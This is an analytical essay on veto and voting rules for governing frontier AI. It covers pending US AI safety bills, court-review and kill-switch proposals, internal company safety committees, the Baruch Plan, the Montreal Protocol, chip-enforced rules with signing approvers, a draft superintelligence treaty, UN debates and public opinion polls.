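The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. This procedure is called unanimous consent, and any of the 100 senators can veto its use. On 29 September 2026, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to passing a bill on an AI safety board this way, so it did not pass.

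In this case, a unanimity rule kept the default of no regulation in place. Even if ninety-nine senators had wanted the board, developers would still have been free to continue without it. The Senate's rule protects people only from new laws, not from the dangers that lead some people to support unanimity.

After Cruz's objection, supporters could still take the bill through the ordinary procedure, where 60 of 100 votes are normally enough to end debate and a simple majority can then pass the bill. In practice, most laws therefore need a supermajority of 60, and blocking them takes 41 senators rather than one. At that threshold, the default determines the outcome for 19 of the possible vote counts, compared with 99 under unanimity.

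The ordinary legislative process had also stalled. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating a separate AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On the morning of the objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that both senators said the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz wanted to go forward and was "frustrated" that the parties had not agreed on the text.

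Earlier that month, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

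In the United States, congressional committees, either chamber of Congress and the president can each stop a bill. If a bill had a 70% chance of passing each of four such stages, independently, it would become law 24% of the time. Buchanan and Tullock would have counted the failed bills as a decision cost. For the affected parties, a failed bill means that the administration's improvised veto stays in place, with no rules about when to use it.

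### Four bills, four rules

Three bills would have given a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, and a fourth would have banned the most dangerous kind. Congress had passed none of the four by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and placed extra duties on the developers that spent the most on AI, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the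 three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because Maloy is a Republican, this is the only one of the three proposals with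 support from both parties.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

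| Bill | Who could stop a release | If no official acts | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Commerce regulator | No release | Introduced 3 December |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Commerce regulator | Release allowed | No formal Republican backer |
| SAFE AI | Commerce secretary | Release allowed if the model meets federal standards | Discussion draft |
| Superintelligence ban | Congress, by banning the whole class | No release | Introduced, not passed |

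These bills match Calabresi and Melamed's three kinds of rule fairly well. MONITOR works like a property rule, except that an official holds the right on the public's behalf and can't be sure what the public would accept. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act is a liability rule. The Sanders and Casar bill is close to an inalienability rule, because a developer could not pay to be exempt from the ban and the people at risk could not waive it.

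The default matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers want to release ten models in a year and the regulator can test only six. Under an approval rule, the other four wait, including any that could repair hospital software. Under a blocking rule, where a release goes ahead unless the regulator stops it, those four go out untested. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to want a well-funded regulator under MONITOR, and much less reason under a blocking rule.

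The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In its comments on a policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The second point favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over MONITOR and FRONTIER, which both rely on independent verification organisations.

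### Liability and delay in the SAFE AI Act

Under the SAFE AI Act's liability clause, developers would be legally responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. People who never bought access, such as the hospital's patients, would therefore have a legal claim. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the clause, it may not cover an attack in which a criminal told the model exactly what to do, because the criminal, though not the developer, would have intended the model's action. Like any liability rule, the clause also can't make a developer pay more than it owns.

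Under the draft, CAISI could also act before a release, by requiring companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Of all the American proposals except the outright ban, this one comes closest to requiring consent while refusal is still easy, since a company that has already spent billions on a model will press hard to release it.

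The Act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and released GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later. At that pace, OpenAI would release roughly seven more models before the main rules applied.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Companies have good reason to dislike this, because every state that gave itself the power to block a release would add another veto. A smaller state might only keep a model from its own residents, but California could stop an Anthropic or OpenAI model everywhere, because both companies are based in San Francisco.

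### Asking a judge first

Anthropic argued for much of 2026 that governments should be able to stop AI companies, including Anthropic itself. On 10 June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company had proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments and to levy fines tied to a company's global revenue. About two days later, the Commerce Department in effect banned Anthropic's new model.

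In October, Anthropic proposed a more specific plan for California. Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* that OpenAI sent the governor its own recommendations five days later. In them, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and safety auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block models.

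Similarly, a federal bill that Anthropic drafted would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. An attack that killed 20 patients and cost $300 million would fall below both thresholds. It is less clear how a court would treat a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, which is 100 deaths on average but most likely none. Neely, an AI governance adviser, expects the result to depend on details such as the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof.

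Requiring a judge's agreement to stop a model creates a small unanimity rule for restricting a release, because a second person must also say "no". The five-assessor example gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that everyone involved independently misjudges a model 16% of the time, and that the developer always wants to release.

| Who must agree to block the model | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
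|---|---|---|
| Either an evaluator or the regulator | 2.5% | 29% |
| The regulator alone | 16% | 16% |
| The regulator and a judge | 29% | 2.5% |
| An evaluator, the attorney general and a judge | 40% | 0.4% |

If half of the models are dangerous, adding the judge to the regulator is worthwhile only when blocking a safe model is worse than releasing a harmful one. If one model in ten is dangerous, it is worthwhile as long as releasing a harmful model is less than nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. Neither condition is likely to hold for a model that could cause a catastrophe. The judge would mostly see the evidence the government chose to present, so the judge's errors would not be independent of the regulator's, and the true figures would be closer to those for the regulator alone.

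Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, since the administration kept two models offline in June without asking a judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

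But the table doesn't account for dishonest officials, and judicial review is mainly useful against them. If an administration blocked a model to punish a company it disliked, a court could ask for evidence of danger and find none. Trahan's complaint about June concerned this kind of unchecked discretion.

A better rule would let the regulator stop a release on its own for a limited period, such as 30 days, after which the developer could release the model unless a court extended the pause. This would protect the affected parties while the evidence was weakest, without making the developer depend indefinitely on one official's goodwill. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act could be used for the initial pause.

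### Switching a model off

Some proposals would let officials act after a release instead. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu of California would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned another kill switch bill in September, though senators expected no quick vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

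A kill switch is an easy veto for developers to accept, because they lose nothing until something goes wrong. It works for models that a company runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights, and it comes too late for anyone harmed before it is used. Anthropic told California that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and preferred narrower steps, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. Those steps would also be easier to use, since an official whose only option is to shut down a model that millions of people rely on will hesitate to do so over a problem at a single hospital.

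### Who can say no inside a company

Inside a developer, executives normally decide on a release and the board can overrule them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Ordinary employees can't block a release. They can argue, refuse to work on a project or resign, but arguing or refusing may get them fired. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was that they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. This is only one side's account, but it might still make a colleague hesitate to report a worrying test result.

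A veto inside a company has to belong to a small body with a limited scope. Giving every employee a veto would not work, because in a company of thousands someone would almost always object.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a committee that could stop a transfer or deployment when it met a condition fixed in advance, such as a credible risk of use in breach of international law. The committee would decide collectively, those affected could appeal, and nobody could punish members for refusing. People from the communities most exposed to harm would sit on it with the same power as the experts. The paper is mainly about military use of university research, but the design could apply to a developer.

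The paper supports the idea with a small model of why ethics reviews fail. When responsibility is spread over six people or offices, each with a 95% chance of coordinating with the next, only about 13% of it remains enforceable (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). With the paper's default figures, competition also reduces restraint to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, among organisations that are free to choose. Even a thorough review then prevents only about 2% of the harm (0.13 × 0.15).

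The model assumes that a veto is 100% enforceable and that restraint equals whatever level the rule requires. If that level is 0.9, the veto prevents 90% of the harm. The model helps explain why voluntary reviews achieve little, but because it assumes the veto works perfectly, it provides no evidence that a real committee would do better.

The comparison with medical research is more persuasive. American institutions that receive federal research money must have a review board approve studies on people. This system grew out of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards can refuse a study before it starts, and their refusal is binding. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the boards vary in quality and that an institution's culture can undermine their independence.

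Medical review boards also consider only the risks to people taking part in a study. A similar board for AI would need to consider mainly the risks to outsiders, because users can accept a model's terms or stay away, while patients in a hospital attacked with the model's help can't.

Sahoo and colleagues would also exempt publication from the veto to protect free inquiry. That is sensible for a paper about a new method, but publishing a model's weights deploys the model, so a committee at an AI developer would need power over their publication.

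Who pays the committee also matters. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to approve its models. Anthropic's proposal for California would have companies pay into a state-run fund that pays the auditors, much as Sweden's nuclear waste fund paid for the municipalities' experts. Auditors paid this way would be better placed to hold a veto than the company's own staff.

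The remaining choice is the voting rule. Sahoo and colleagues give the example of a committee with two academics, one ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of affected communities. If a release needs three of the five votes, the experts can approve it over the objections of both representatives. If it needs all five, any one member can hold out for a concession. If it needs four, the two representatives can block it together, but neither can alone. Under any of these rules, the company's rivals could still release a similar model without asking a committee.

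## Voting rules in international agreements on dangerous technology

A company's safety committee can't stop a rival from deploying a high-risk AI capability, nor can a national law stop a developer abroad. Stopping either requires an agreement between states, and those states must then decide what voting rules to use for changing the agreement and punishing violators.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a UN commission of twelve countries. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

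Baruch wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, but the Security Council veto could prevent it. Under the UN Charter, the Council could impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) objected, so a permanent member caught building a bomb could veto its own punishment. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not propose changing the veto on any other subject.

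He also based his argument on how quickly a country could build a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized an atomic plant on its own soil might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, he feared that the decision cost of getting the last country's consent could be an atomic war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied that agreement among the five powers was the basis of the Council's work and that dropping it would contradict the Charter. He wanted the veto only over punishment, and Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that he accepted majority decisions by the inspectors in their routine work.

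The commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, on 30 December 1946. Ten countries voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This result helps explain why the Soviet Union feared being outvoted. If penalties had needed the votes of eight of these twelve countries, blocking one would have taken five votes, and the Soviet Union could count on only its own and Poland's. Only a threshold of at least eleven would have protected it. Soviet officials later complained that the control agency would be a trust that the United States dominated through a reliable majority.

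However, the veto may not have been the main obstacle. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and the American plan would have left the United States with the only bombs until the controls were working. Gromyko countered by proposing to ban the weapons first.

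American tactics did not help the negotiations. According to the Department of Energy, Baruch added the penalties and the ban on vetoes to an earlier government report. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow, had expressed displeasure at this rigidity.

The ten votes settled little because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's findings. A state that holds a veto can usually use it to block the veto's removal, so voting rules are best debated before anyone signs.

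A narrower proposal would have barred only the accused country from voting. The Charter already makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though not when it votes on enforcement. Under the proposal, permanent members could still have used the veto to protect allies, as the Soviet Union might have done for Poland or the United States for Britain, but not to protect themselves. Both sides may also have exaggerated how much the veto mattered. The commission reported that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence, which they could exercise without a vote.

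### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets most countries overrule a few. Under Article 2, the parties first try to agree by consensus on tighter limits for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can tighten the limits, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted no. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

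Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. The developing countries could supply the required 100 votes alone, but the change also needs the support of at least 21 developed countries. If all 40 developed countries agree, they need 60 developing countries to reach 100 votes. Each group can therefore veto the change, but no single country can, so a country that holds out has little bargaining power.

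The parties have so far agreed on every such change by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged them to agree. A fund set up in 1990, which pays developing countries for the cost of switching to safer chemicals, also encouraged them. A country that still objects can leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

An AI treaty could copy this by setting an initial limit on the size of training runs and letting a qualified majority lower it later. But very few countries build frontier AI. If the two groups were "countries with frontier developers" and "everyone else", and the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority of that group would require both countries, so each would again have a veto.

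The protocol's original rule required a two-thirds majority that also accounted for at least half the parties' consumption of the chemicals. An AI version based on chip ownership would give a veto to any country that owned more than half the chips. Either formula would work better if frontier AI development were spread across more countries.

### Building the voting rule into the chip

Ozone negotiators had to trust governments to carry out what they had agreed. *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would enforce the rules themselves. A security processor on each chip might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require a software update with the right digital signatures. A government that lost a vote could not ignore the result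 when using these chips.

The basic design, in the paper's Appendix A, works as follows:

1. A few major states or blocs act as approvers. Each has a secret key for signing updates, and manufacturers build the matching public keys into every chip.
2. New rules need the signature of every approver.
3. Each set of rules expires, perhaps after three months. A chip that has no valid rules locks down.
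4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Requiring every signature makes it hard for one group of states to use the rules for its own political ends. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the level of restriction. Suppose three approvers are considering a ban on one kind of training. The first would support the ban if that training had at least a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the second at 1%, and the third only at 5%. If they all estimate the chance at 3%, the first two sign, the third refuses, and the training continues. Adding more approvers would either leave the highest threshold at 5% or raise it.

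The result reverses if the chips start with the ban in place. Lifting it then needs every signature, and the first approver refuses until the risk falls below 0.1%. The same three governments, under the same voting rule, would tolerate fifty times as much risk if the chips started without the ban as they would if the chips started with it. Aarne and Petrie think starting with strict rules and relaxing them might make sense after a major accident that convinced everyone the danger was real but left its extent unclear. A "ratchet" that only allows rules to be loosened would also protect chip owners from abusive new ones, but nobody could tighten the rules when new evidence of danger appeared.

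### What happens when the rules expire

Rules have to expire because governments might otherwise never install new ones. A state could agree to a tighter limit, wait for its rivals to update their chips, and keep its own chips on the old rules. But expiry also gives more power to an approver who refuses to sign. If the current rules continued by default, that approver could only prevent a change. If they expire at the end of March, the approver can threaten to shut down every controlled AI chip in the world on 1 April unless the others hand over, say, their best models.

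If one approver's refusal disables everyone's chips, that approver has an unusually strong form of holdout. The problem is worse if the approver has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only the other parties' chips.

The power to extend the old rules weakens the threat, though it creates an opportunity to cheat. If one signature is enough for an extension, a state can publicly sign a tighter update and privately sign an extension for its own data centres. The chips there have no way of knowing that new rules exist. With five approvers, the choice looks like this:

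| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | States that could secretly keep the old rules | States that could force a shutdown by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any 1 | All 5 |
| 2 | Any 2 | Any 4 |
| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 | Any 4 | Any 2 |
| 5 | All 5 | Any 1 |

A majority of three protects equally against both abuses, so it is a good choice when neither is clearly worse. It protects less well in a very small group, because any two of three approvers can threaten a shutdown to win concessions from the third.

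Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove to outsiders which rules they are running, although a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's key could sit inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so it can't produce two conflicting updates. They leave the device's details to later research.

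Extending the rules is not neutral either, because a deadlock among approvers then favours whoever wants weaker controls. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four three-month extensions of the same limit, developers could train models that would have needed three times the limit a year earlier.

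### Replacing the approvers with a vote

The alternative to unanimity is *k*-of-*n* voting, in which new rules need *k* of *n* votes, so no small state could block a rule that nearly everyone wanted. Larger states could have more votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

Major states would worry about being outvoted by a coalition. If 67 of 100 votes can pass a rule, a state needs 34 votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which is 33, but the other 67 votes could still pass the rule. Without enough votes to block, a state might face a rule that slowed down the type of chip or model used mainly by its own companies, or pressure to share its technology. There is no reliable test of whether a technical rule is neutral, so the majority could always call such a rule a safety measure. Aarne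 and Petrie concentrate on the approver design because they expect major states to insist on what amounts to a veto.

They also see the appeal of letting the other states outvote one, since this could stop a single country from gaining too much power through AI. States might agree to this if they did not know which of them would later be outvoted. Buchanan's argument for choosing rules in advance depends on the same uncertainty, which is hard to imagine when everyone knows where the leading developers are.

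Smaller states could share one approver's key as a bloc. This would give them a joint veto, but they would need a rule for deciding when to use it. If fifty states decide by majority, 26 of them can sign on behalf of the other 24.

### A fallback, and a reason to keep the veto

Chips whose rules expire could revert to a permanent baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, instead of locking down completely. The baseline would always permit small-scale computing and might let people keep running models that the approvers had already confirmed as safe. For example, a hospital could keep using its existing software while governments debated the next model.

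The fallback makes both voting systems easier to accept. An approver who refuses to sign does less damage, so threatening to refuse gives them less leverage. A state that loses a *k*-of-*n* vote can decline the new rules and stay under the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

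If such a system can be built, governments might decide to keep the veto that each approver gains when rules expire. Research chips would stop working unless every approver renewed the rules for them, while chips that only run existing models would continue under the baseline rules. Further AI development would then require the continuing consent of all the major stakeholders, which could be justified for something that might endanger everyone.

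This design comes closest to Wicksell's idea of all those proposed for AI. Like Neeman's split right, it allows some activity freely and requires consent for the rest. It also has a better default than most vetoes, because refusal stops new risks without taking away benefits that people already have. Its weakness is the list of approvers. An approver with no AI industry of its own gives up little by refusing and could demand a lot in return for its consent. Countries that are not on the list bear the risk without a vote.

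### Would states stay in?

Appendix B of the paper gives a simple model of whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement. Each side values the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *V*, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If one side cheats, a race begins. The race ends in a catastrophe for both sides with probability *d*. Otherwise, the cheater wins with probability *w*. Cheating is therefore worth *V*(1 − *d*)*w* on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

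In Aarne and Petrie's main example, *V* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning. That seems unlikely if others would notice quickly. The table shows how much this threshold depends on *V*.

| Value of winning | Chance of winning needed if *d* = 10% | Chance of winning needed if *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
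| 5 | 22% | 29% |

Two evenly matched rivals each win half the time, so in the last row cheating is worthwhile even without a head start. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that *V* would lie between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. By choosing 1.5, they assume that governments care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.5, the 74% in the main example would fall to 61%. The paper also has an error in one formula, which puts the value of *d* above which cheating is never worthwhile at 1/*V*. The model's own inequality gives 1 − 1/*V*. For *V* = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so on this point the agreement is more stable than the printed formula implies.

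A unanimity rule affects *w* because a state that has escaped the controls on its own chips can prolong its lead by refusing to sign an update that would free everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on inspection, which the other side can abandon as soon as it detects cheating, would probably be more stable than one built into the chips. Requiring only two of three signatures would partly solve the problem, since the two honest states could free their own chips without the cheater's signature. This wouldn't work with only two powers, because the honest one would still need the cheater to sign.

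Persuading the leading country to join an agreement may be harder than keeping it in. If the country has an 80% chance of winning a race, values winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and places no value on losing or catastrophe, joining makes sense only if it believes the race has more than about a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe. Its rival could offer concessions to make up the difference, but these would compensate the country creating much of the risk.

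### A treaty run by two governments

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in 2025, used about three times as many in training.

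An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would manage the details. The threshold depends on the decision:

| Decision | Who must agree | If one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty | Both council members | No amendment |
| Changing the training limit | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes | The old limit stays |
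| Changing the limit in an emergency | The director-general alone, for 30 days | The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it |
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | An American and a Chinese inspector, both in writing | No training |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Both council members | No inspection |
| Sabotaging or attacking a suspected violator | Any party to the treaty, alone | Nobody else's consent is needed |

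Medium-sized training runs can't proceed without unanimous approval, though only two parties vote, and they vote on training rather than release. The best feature is the emergency rule, which lets one official act at once on a new danger but not keep a restriction in force for long, much like a regulator who can pause a release for 30 days before asking a judge.

The agreement has no separate voting procedure for ending the halt. Its duration is unlimited, so lifting the central ban would take an amendment, which both governments must support. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for doing so, including a field of safety research with a years-long record of success and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, but the treaty text doesn't make the vote depend on them. Two governments that wanted to resume could therefore do so at any time. If they disagree, the more cautious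 government can keep the halt in place, and the less cautious one can block tighter limits.

All other countries would have obligations but no vote. They could suggest amendments, attend a conference every three years, and speak at council meetings if invited. The council could add members, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. Adding members does make necessary changes harder to pass. If each member independently blocks a necessary change 10% of the time, the change passes 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 35% with ten. This calculation leaves out what the excluded countries lose when two superpowers agree on something that suits only themselves.

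The agreement deliberately makes leaving difficult. A country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision. Even after it leaves, other countries may attack its facilities if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. A small country that joined would be consenting in advance to nearly everything the council did later. The United States or China could probably ignore these terms, since nobody could safely enforce them against either.

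The draft also brings back Baruch's problem, because inspections need consensus and either superpower can therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. It can also veto a finding that it broke the rules. Scher and colleagues get around this by letting the two countries use their own intelligence services and letting any party take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from cyber sabotage to air strikes, which the council reviews afterwards.

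Letting any country act without a vote makes enforcement fast, but it creates the unilateralist's curse, in which one country's mistake is enough to trigger action. If five countries each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival was about to build superintelligence, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. A better rule might let a country block inspections elsewhere but never on its own territory. On a council of two countries, each could then order inspections of the other, which is roughly what both would want if they meant to comply.

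### The United Nations in 2026

Singapore wants a wider agreement than a council of two. In a speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for countries to explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he thought it too late for a halt and wanted shared standards, testing before deployment, and ways to intervene when systems misbehave. He also said that all states, including those without advanced models, needed a meaningful stake.

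Balakrishnan did not propose a voting rule. This is normal for a framework convention, which usually sets out principles and institutions first and leaves binding limits for later, but the omission can last for decades. Countries that joined the UN climate convention in the 1990s never agreed on the voting clause in their rules of procedure, so they still take most important decisions by consensus. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, included a voting rule from the start.

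Each country also has a veto over its own obligations under international law, since a treaty binds only the countries that join it. If the United States stayed out of Singapore's convention, American developers could release whatever American law allowed. That week, Finland and Norway led more than twenty countries and the European Union in signing a declaration for binding government oversight of frontier AI. Their support can't replace that of the countries where the leading developers are based.

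The Security Council can bind every UN member, and it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so any binding Council decision on AI would need the same two governments as Scher and colleagues' draft. Britain, France and Russia would also have to not veto it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

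In November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Abstentions don't count, so the draft passed with 58% of the vote. It would have failed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 votes, or a rule requiring a majority of all 193 UN members, which would have required 97.

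The objections were largely about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text prejudged a separate UN process, while Britain said the vote proved there was no consensus. The result is weak evidence of how countries would vote on a treaty that imposed real burdens, because Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding and this vote wasn't about limits on dangerous models or a voting rule for setting them.

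Talks on autonomous weapons show more clearly how a voting threshold can affect the outcome. Legal AF (2026), in *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE*, describes a 163–5 committee vote on such weapons, followed in November by a conference in Geneva that ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so a single objector can block a mandate, whereas the committee in New York could pass a recommendation despite five votes against it.

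The table compares the main rules. For the chip designs and the draft treaty, it shows the vote needed to change the central limits.

| Agreement or proposal | Who votes | Threshold | Default if they disagree | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council penalties | 15 members today | Nine votes and no veto from the permanent five | No penalty | The Charter has no exit clause |
| Baruch Plan penalties | Left for the treaty to settle | No country has a veto | Left for the treaty to settle | Baruch's speech did not cover it |
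| Montreal Protocol, tighter limits | All parties | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and developed countries | Existing limits stay | One year's notice, after four years |
| Chip rules with approvers | A few major states or blocs | All of them; a majority can extend old rules | Old rules if extended; otherwise lockdown or the baseline | Gradual, by making chips without the controls |
| Chip rules by *k* of *n* | Member states, perhaps with unequal votes | *k* of *n* votes | Old rules if extended; otherwise lockdown or the baseline | Gradual, by making chips without the controls |
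| Draft superintelligence agreement | United States and China | Both | The halt continues | 12 months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters |
| Singapore's framework convention | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

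## What people say they would accept

Pollsters surveyed many Americans in 2026, and most thought AI was moving too fast. Neither side came near unanimity. If the public voted under a two-thirds rule, the result would be too close to call.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September. In it, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% against 54%). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives similar figures for February: 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right and 16% not sure. In early May, YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly.

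As a crude exercise, suppose that everyone who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast would vote against a release and everyone else would vote for it. A release that needed two-thirds of the vote would fail badly, with 36%. A restriction that needed two-thirds would also fail, with 64%. But the margin of error is 2.9 points, so the true figure could be from about 61% to 67%, and we can't tell from the poll whether the restriction would pass.

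The way undecided people are counted can also change the result. Pew's 63% is 75% of those who gave an opinion, so a proposal to restrict that needed two-thirds support would fail if "not sure" counted as a no, but pass easily if it counted as an abstention.

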